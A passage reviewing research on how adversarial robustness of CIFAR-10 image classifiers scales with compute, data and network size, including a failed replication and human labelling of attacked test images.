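Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) found even slower progress in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*. They trained 320 WideResNets on CIFAR-10, varying the size, loss, activation function, number of attack steps and length of training. The best robust accuracy grew only as the 0.01 power of computation, so ten times as much computation would raise it from 58% to about 59.4%.

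Data may explain part of the difference between the two studies. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues used at most one million generated images, while Bartoldson and colleagues increased the data along with network size. In the 2023 study, network size also mattered more when the training data included generated images. Without them, robustness depended more on the loss function and on whether training used weight averaging.

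They tried to repeat an earlier result by training WRN-70-16 with what they believed were the published settings. Their network got 59.9% under AutoAttack, while the original paper had reported 63.6%. They checked the code and settings carefully but never found the cause. The 3.7-point gap is larger than most differences between network sizes in these experiments, so comparisons of sizes are hard to trust if the networks come from different training code.

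Scale alone is also unlikely to bring robust accuracy close to 100%. With perfect images and unlimited network size, the formula by Bartoldson and colleagues gives a loss of 0.48, which corresponds to about 90% robust accuracy. They estimate that reaching 90% would take about 10³⁰ operations, roughly 700 million times as many as they used for WRN-94-16.

Part of this limit comes from the test. Three members of the team labelled the 2,629 attacked test pictures that fooled WRN-94-16. Assuming they would have labelled all the other attacked pictures correctly, their average accuracy was 90.5%. The attack had made some of the pictures look like a different animal. Three people is a very small sample, but some pictures attacked at 8/255 probably no longer have a clear correct answer, so no network of any size could be expected to get them right.

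*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) suggests that larger networks cope better with damaged or unusual pictures. However, it covers networks without adversarial training and mostly weaker perturbations, so it cannot show whether larger networks gain more or less from adversarial training than smaller ones.
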